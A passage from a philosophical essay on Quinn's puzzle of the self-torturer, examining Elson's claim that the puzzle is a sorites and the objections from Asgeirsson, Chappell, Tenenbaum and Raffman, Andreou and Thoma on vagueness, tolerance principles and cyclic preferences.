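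Elson calls the tolerance principle behind the puzzle Torturer-Tolerance: "If setting k does not maximize utility, then setting (k+1) does ..." Setting 0 clearly doesn't maximise her utility, so if the principle held for every setting, no setting would maximise it, and she would have no best place to stop. In the exact model, the principle fails at k = 9, because setting 10 is the best and setting 9 isn't. In the vague version, it fails at 8, 9 or 10, depending on the weight, but it is false on every sharpening.

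Given his assumptions about the case, Elson treats Torturer-Tolerance as equivalent to the claim that the self-torturer always maximises utility by turning the dial. The wording of Torturer-Tolerance doesn't quite fit that claim. If every turn raised her utility, setting 1,000 would be best, and Torturer-Tolerance would fail at the last step. Asgeirsson avoids this problem with a version on which, if $10,000 makes up for one turn, it also makes up for the next. That version is also false in Elson's exact model, where $10,000 makes up for the tenth turn but not the eleventh.

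A reviewer of Elson's paper asked why anyone would believe Torturer-Tolerance. It is less obvious than the claim that one grain can't matter to a heap, because to find the best setting, the self-torturer has to find where the slope of one curve overtakes that of another. Elson first answers that we clearly find it compelling that each turn is worth taking, or the puzzle wouldn't trouble us, but he admits that this dodges the question.

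Elson's fuller answer is that Torturer-Tolerance appeals to us for the same reason as other tolerance principles. No particular setting in the borderline zone seems a credible tipping point, so we conclude that there is none. Only about five sizes of pile are borderline cairns, and that was enough for a sorites. On a dial with a thousand settings, the borderline zone may be much wider. This explains well why the self-torturer can't find the best place to stop. It less clearly explains why another turn still looks like a bargain at setting 900, which may be far above the borderline zone.

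If Elson is right, the vagueness lies in the judgement that Tenenbaum and Raffman call the source of the puzzle. The self-torturer goes from turns that clearly benefit her to turns that clearly harm her, and she is trying to decide where the beneficial ones end. Since they do end, she needs no special permission to stop.

### Where she should stop

Elson also suggests that the self-torturer should turn the dial a few times and stop somewhere in the borderline zone. His reasons depend on what vagueness is.

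For epistemicists, one setting is best, but the self-torturer doesn't know which. She has an ordinary problem of acting under ignorance, except that she is ignorant of a fact about her own preferences. Elson says little more about this, and on this view she may not be free to stop wherever she likes in the zone. If she thinks that weights of 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, for example, her expected utility is highest at setting 10, and the orthodox theory requires her to stop there.

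Indeterminists can give her more freedom. If she stops at 8 or 12, she determinately fails to maximise utility, because on every sharpening 9 is better than 8 and 11 is better than 12. If she stops at 9, 10 or 11, it is indeterminate whether she maximises, and none of the three is determinately better than another. Elson thinks it plausible that she should choose a setting where it is indeterminate whether she maximises over one where she determinately doesn't. He compares her to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, and says she should simply pick one of the three.

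In his paper on Katie's holiday, Elson argues that arbitrary choice is all that remains when there is no determinate reason to prefer one option. A person can choose arbitrarily by tossing a coin or by adopting a general policy for borderline cases. But he notes that someone with unlimited freedom to pick can lose money. Katie might give up Churchill for Florida, and then Florida for the same Churchill trip at 5 kronor more. Each choice looks permissible, but together they leave her with the trip she started with and less money. The self-torturer does not face this risk within the borderline zone, because every setting there is best on some sharpening.

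Elson adds that it isn't always right to prefer an indeterminate result to a determinate one. Suppose one option certainly gives you 80 utils, and it is indeterminate whether the other gives you 100 or 10. You should take the 80. He doesn't think this point applies to the self-torturer, and he is right that it gives her no reason to stop outside the zone, since some setting inside is always determinately better than one outside. But it might give her a reason to prefer the middle of the zone. In the example above, setting 10 is never more than 0.4 utils below the best, while setting 11 is 2.1 below it if the weight is 4.

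### What Elson concedes

Elson's official conclusion is only that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not shown that the self-torturer's case is something other than a sorites. He doesn't claim to have given a full account of the puzzle, and he says nobody else has either.

Elson also assumes that tolerance principles are false. Someone who accepted them could also accept Torturer-Tolerance, and then Elson's defence of the orthodox theory would fail. He thinks theories that reject tolerance principles are overwhelmingly plausible and popular, and adds that doubts about these theories would not show that vague projects don't give rise to sorites.

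Elson's largest concession concerns turns that the self-torturer can't feel. He says that pain is bad only because it feels bad, so if another turn makes no difference to how she feels, it is hard to see how she could be justified in refusing $10,000. Such turns lead to a phenomenal sorites, in which each experience in a series seems exactly like the one before, but the last is plainly different from the first, as when sounds go from quiet to loud or patches of colour go from orange to red. Elson finds this paradox "particularly nasty" and sets it aside by supposing that each turn hurts slightly more. He grants that this assumption, which Tenenbaum and Raffman also make, substantially weakens Quinn's puzzle.

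## Do the objections to Elson succeed?

### Does Elson assume his conclusion?

Elson infers that the self-torturer should stop well before setting 1,000 from the falsity of Torturer-Tolerance, the principle that if setting k does not maximise her utility, neither does setting k + 1. But the principle would also be false if every turn raised her utility, since setting 1,000 would then maximise it and setting 999 would not. Its falsity therefore does not rule out that her utility is highest at setting 1,000.

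Regardless of vagueness, the principle is false on any utility function that doesn't put the maximum at 0, because one of 1,001 numbers must be the largest (or several must tie). To place the peak earlier, Elson needs two more premises. The first is that the self-torturer prefers 0 to the late settings, which everyone accepts. The second is that her preferences fit a utility function, which he builds into his model from the start.

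Quinn's side denies the second premise. If the self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, we can read "maximises utility" as "is a setting to which she prefers no other". No setting meets this condition, since she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, and prefers 0 to 1,000. Torturer-Tolerance is then true at every step. So whether Torturer-Tolerance is false depends on whether her preferences fit a utility function, and the two sides disagree about that.

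How much this weakens Elson's reply depends on what he set out to prove. In a footnote, Tenenbaum and Raffman infer that the puzzle is not a sorites from the fact that the self-torturer has to compare pain with money. Elson models someone who makes such comparisons and still faces a sorites. One coherent example is enough to show that the inference is invalid, even if Quinn's self-torturer is different, so Elson's official conclusion survives. But he also writes that "since the Puzzle is a sorites", special permissions to depart from maximising are "otiose". That stronger claim depends on the utility function, for which he gives no independent argument.

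Asgeirsson's version of the principle, on which a turn worth taking is always followed by another, would serve Elson better, because if it is false, the turns stop being worth taking at some point. But not every principle with this structure is false. Ruth Chang, whose work Asgeirsson discusses, points out that mathematical induction has the same structure and is sound. We know that the principle about heaps is false because five grains clearly aren't a heap. Elson would need a turn that clearly isn't worth taking, and his critics don't think there is one.

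### Can she check each turn separately?

Asgeirsson makes this the centre of his objection. In a real sorites, he argues, the tolerance principle is an independent premise. We can see that 10,000 grains form a heap, but in the middle of the series we can't tell by looking, and only the principle takes us further, so we are free to reject it. The self-torturer doesn't need a principle to get from one turn to the next. At any setting she can consider the new offer by itself and find that it is worth taking. If turns 500 and 501 are both worth taking, then the conditional "if turn 500 is worth taking, so is turn 501" is true. The same goes for every other pair, so the tolerance principle follows from the case itself, and we can't reject it without rejecting part of the case.

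He supports this with a test that uses a logic developed by Elia Zardini. In this logic, a reason to believe something can come from the case itself or from an inference, and a conclusion we accept only by inference can't be the starting point for another inference. This blocks the paradox of the heap. If we remove grains one at a time, at some point we can no longer tell by looking that the rest form a heap. We can infer that they do at that point, but we can't use that conclusion to infer that they still do after we remove another grain.

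Asgeirsson finds that the test also blocks Chang's argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. Chang starts with Talentlessi, an imaginary painter so bad that he is plainly less creative than Mozart, and improves him in small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level. Her principle is that one small improvement never makes comparable artists incomparable. As the painter approaches Michelangelo's level, we have less and less reason, apart from the principle, to think he is comparable to Mozart, so the argument fails the test. The self-torturer's reasoning passes, in Asgeirsson's view, because the self-torturer has a fresh reason to take the money at every setting.

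When the self-torturer considers the offer at setting 900, she knows how much money she would get and how little her pain would change. Asgeirsson's argument also requires her to know that taking the money maximises her utility. He treats this as a feature of the case, but Elson disputes it. Nor can taking the money maximise utility at every setting for anyone who has a utility function and prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

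Quinn describes the self-torturer as preferring each next setting, but Tenenbaum and Raffman treat whether she is rational as a separate question. They say that we can stipulate that someone makes the self-torturer's choices, and that a defender of the orthodox theory will deny that the preferences behind them are rational. She may learn what she prefers by considering each offer separately, but that doesn't show that the preference is reasonable.

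Asgeirsson's objection therefore doesn't prove that the tolerance principle is true, but it does show a difference between the self-torturer and the heap. Nobody thinks five grains are a heap, but many people who imagine themselves at setting 999 would still think the last $10,000 a bargain. Asgeirsson finds it counterintuitive that, on Elson's analysis, it is not rational to prefer setting 1,000 to 999. If the last turn lies far above the borderline zone, vagueness explains its appeal poorly.

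Voorhoeve and Binmore argue instead that familiar mental shortcuts mislead us when we judge that money always makes up for a small difference in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people often correct such errors once they see that their choices run in a circle. In this puzzle, they say, we see the circle and still don't know which preference to change. That is true, but Elson's view would lead us to expect it, because if it is vague where the good bargains end, we can know that they end somewhere without knowing which one to refuse.

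### Refusing a single offer

If the good bargains end, they also end for someone who gets only one offer. In Elson's exact model, someone already at setting 10 should refuse a single, final offer of $10,000. This contradicts Non-Segmentation, and Barry, the man with back pain, might have to turn down his one injection. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer has preferences that would lead him to refuse, though they don't deny that a rational person could have them.

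Richard Chappell (2016), in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer*, accepts the consequence and argues for it. Suppose that 100 turns taken together are a bad deal, because the pain they add outweighs the $1 million they bring. Write pᵢ for the harm of the pain that turn i adds and mᵢ for the value of its payment. Then

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ > m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀₀.

On average, then, a turn does more harm than good, so at least one turn is not worth the money. If all the turns are alike, none is worth it. If later turns are worse than earlier ones, because money matters less as she gets richer or pain matters more as it gets worse, the first few may be worth it but the hundredth is not.

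In a follow-up post, *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), Chappell replaces the money with pleasure. Each turn now brings a short burst of euphoria and a small, permanent increase in chronic pain. A thousand turns would clearly be a terrible deal, and each burst is as good as any other, so Chappell concludes that even the first turn is irrational. When a reader objects that pleasure may also lose value with repetition, he changes the reward to relief from an hour-long migraine each day, with each turn relieving it for one day. After 1,000 turns, the person is left in permanent pain worse than a migraine. In his view, the original case seems more puzzling only because the first few payments may be worth having. Another reader says, for example, that $10,000 would pay off half the student debt that already makes him suffer.

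The averaging argument assumes that every turn has a fixed harm and benefit and that these add up. Defenders of cyclic preferences will deny this and say that 100 turns can be a bad deal even though each turn is a good one. Chappell hasn't refuted their position without assuming something they reject, but he has made it harder to hold, because they must explain why the whole series is so bad if the benefit of every turn outweighs its harm.

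Tenenbaum and Raffman claim that the series ruins the project of leading a relatively painless life, though no single turn does. Chappell first repeats Elson's point that if the series ruins the project, some turn must cross the line, even if it is indeterminate which. He then asks why anyone should care about the line. Suppose that a life becomes a borderline case of "relatively pain-free" after 20 units of pain, and clearly stops being one after 25. It would be odd to prefer an increase from 0 to 19 to one from 19 to 25 just because the second crosses the border. "Pain is pain," he writes. Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer that six more units may matter a great deal to someone who is already suffering. But the reason would then be how bad the pain is, which a utility function can represent.

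Anyone who rejects Non-Segmentation still owes Tenenbaum and Raffman an explanation of its appeal. Elson gives none, but we can draw one from his model. Near the peak, the self-torturer's utility hardly changes. Going from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.8 utils, so one turn too many does her little harm, and we could easily mistake it for a good bargain. Barry's pain is about as bad as the pain at a sensible stopping point, so we may be making this kind of mistake about him. The explanation doesn't work far above the peak, where each turn lowers her utility by more than the last.

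### Steps too small to feel

Chappell's argument also assumes that each turn adds some pain to the total. Quinn hoped that every turn could be too small for any comparison to reveal, but thought whether this was possible was an open empirical question. Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that it is impossible, because some neighbouring settings must differ in how they compare with a third.

For example, suppose that 41 is the lowest setting she can tell from 0. She can't feel any difference between 40 and 41 when she compares them directly, but she can discover that they differ by triangulation, which means comparing each with 0 and finding that only 41 feels different from it.

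The proof guarantees a difference only between some neighbouring settings, but many more could easily differ. If the lowest setting the self-torturer can tell from 1 is 42, the lowest she can tell from 2 is 43, and so on, then triangulation reveals every turn from the forty-first onwards.

It is less clear that these differences matter to her if, as Elson says, pain is bad only because it feels bad. In a 2011 blog post with the same title as Quinn's paper, *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Chappell says that two pains may "feel the same" in the sense that the self-torturer can't tell them apart, or in the sense that the experiences are exactly alike. The first relation isn't transitive, but the second is, because it is a kind of identity. The pain at 41 may therefore feel slightly worse than the pain at 40 even if the self-torturer doesn't notice. Chappell adds that a tiny increase may be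 a large harm if it lasts for life.

One reader of the post doubts that it makes sense to speak of a difference in experience that the person can't detect. Chappell answers that it would be stranger to assume we are infallible about our own experiences. Another reader suggests that two experiences feel the same only if no third experience is distinguishable from one and not from the other. By that standard, settings 40 and 41 feel different. This gives Elson a possible answer to the difficulty he set aside, if the self-torturer's pain can be made worse by a difference she can detect only by comparing both experiences with a third. Someone who thinks that only the pain she notices at the moment is bad will not accept this answer.

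### Transitivity and a smaller money pump

If Elson is right, the self-torturer's large cycle disappears. On every sharpening of her preferences, each setting has a numerical value, so her preferences are transitive. She no longer prefers each setting to the one before it, and she has no reason to go to 1,000, repay everything and start again.

Vagueness may still expose her to a smaller loss. Elson lets her pick freely among borderline settings, at least if indeterminists are right about vagueness. On Quinn's dial this is harmless, because she can't turn back. Suppose, though, that she is at setting 10 and can go to 11, and can then return to 10 for a fee worth 0.1 utils. With money weights of 4, 5 and 6, her options have these utilities:

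| Option | Money weight 4 | Money weight 5 | Money weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 10 | 23.5 | 33.5 | 43.5 |
| Setting 11 | 21.7 | 32.7 | 43.7 |
| Setting 10, less the fee | 23.4 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

Going from setting 10 to 11 is an improvement if the weight is 6, and going back is an improvement if the weight is 4 or 5, so neither move is determinately a mistake. But she ends up back at setting 10 minus the fee, which is worse on every sharpening than where she started. If the offers continue, she can lose the fee again and again.

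Epistemicists can avoid this result if the self-torturer thinks the three weights equally likely, since she should then stay at setting 10. An indeterminist could tell her to choose one weight and keep to it, or to avoid any series of choices that leaves her determinately worse off than another she could have made. Either rule would make what she may do now depend on what she did earlier. Elson's defence was supposed to make such departures from orthodox theory unnecessary, although here the rule would settle only small choices within the borderline zone.

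Other philosophers accept the large cycle and try to show that it is harmless. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that someone with such preferences can rationally follow them exactly, wherever she ends up. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer also has views about the series as a whole. If she had to pick one setting from the entire dial, she would never pick the last, but she ends up there if she follows her preferences one pair at a time.

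Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational, but she thinks the self-torturer should show restraint. Preferences are relational, since they compare one option with another. We also make what she calls categorial appraisals, which put an option in a category such as "good" or "poor". Andreou holds that instrumental rationality must take both into account. As Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, explains the view, no single turn takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to a clearly mediocre one, so she can't use the categories to decide which offer to refuse. Instead, Andreou's requirement to end up in the highest available category applies to the whole series of choices.

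Categories alone don't rule out every money pump, because a great option may still be great after a small fee. Andreou therefore adds that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse than another available option in one respect and otherwise identical to it. This principle would also prevent the small loss in Elson's borderline zone, since setting 10 minus the fee is the same as setting 10 except for the lost money.

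Thoma argues that Andreou could do without the categories by applying a rule from Nicholas Miller's work on tournaments to the agent's preferences over the whole series. Option A "covers" option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she likes less than B. The rule is that she should never end up with a covered option. For example, a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money would normally cover setting 1,000, because she prefers it to 1,000 and also to 999 and any other setting she likes less than 1,000. The rule would exclude the agonising settings even though her preferences remain cyclic, but it would sometimes require her to refuse an offer she prefers to accept.

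Thoma doubts, however, that either preferences or categories are the ultimate standard of rationality. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain and more money, and form an overall preference only after weighing them. They can weigh these wrongly and end up with preferences that misrepresent what they care about. Thoma doesn't apply this point to Elson, but it would help him, because it explains how the self-torturer could sincerely prefer 901 to 900 and still be wrong by her own standards.
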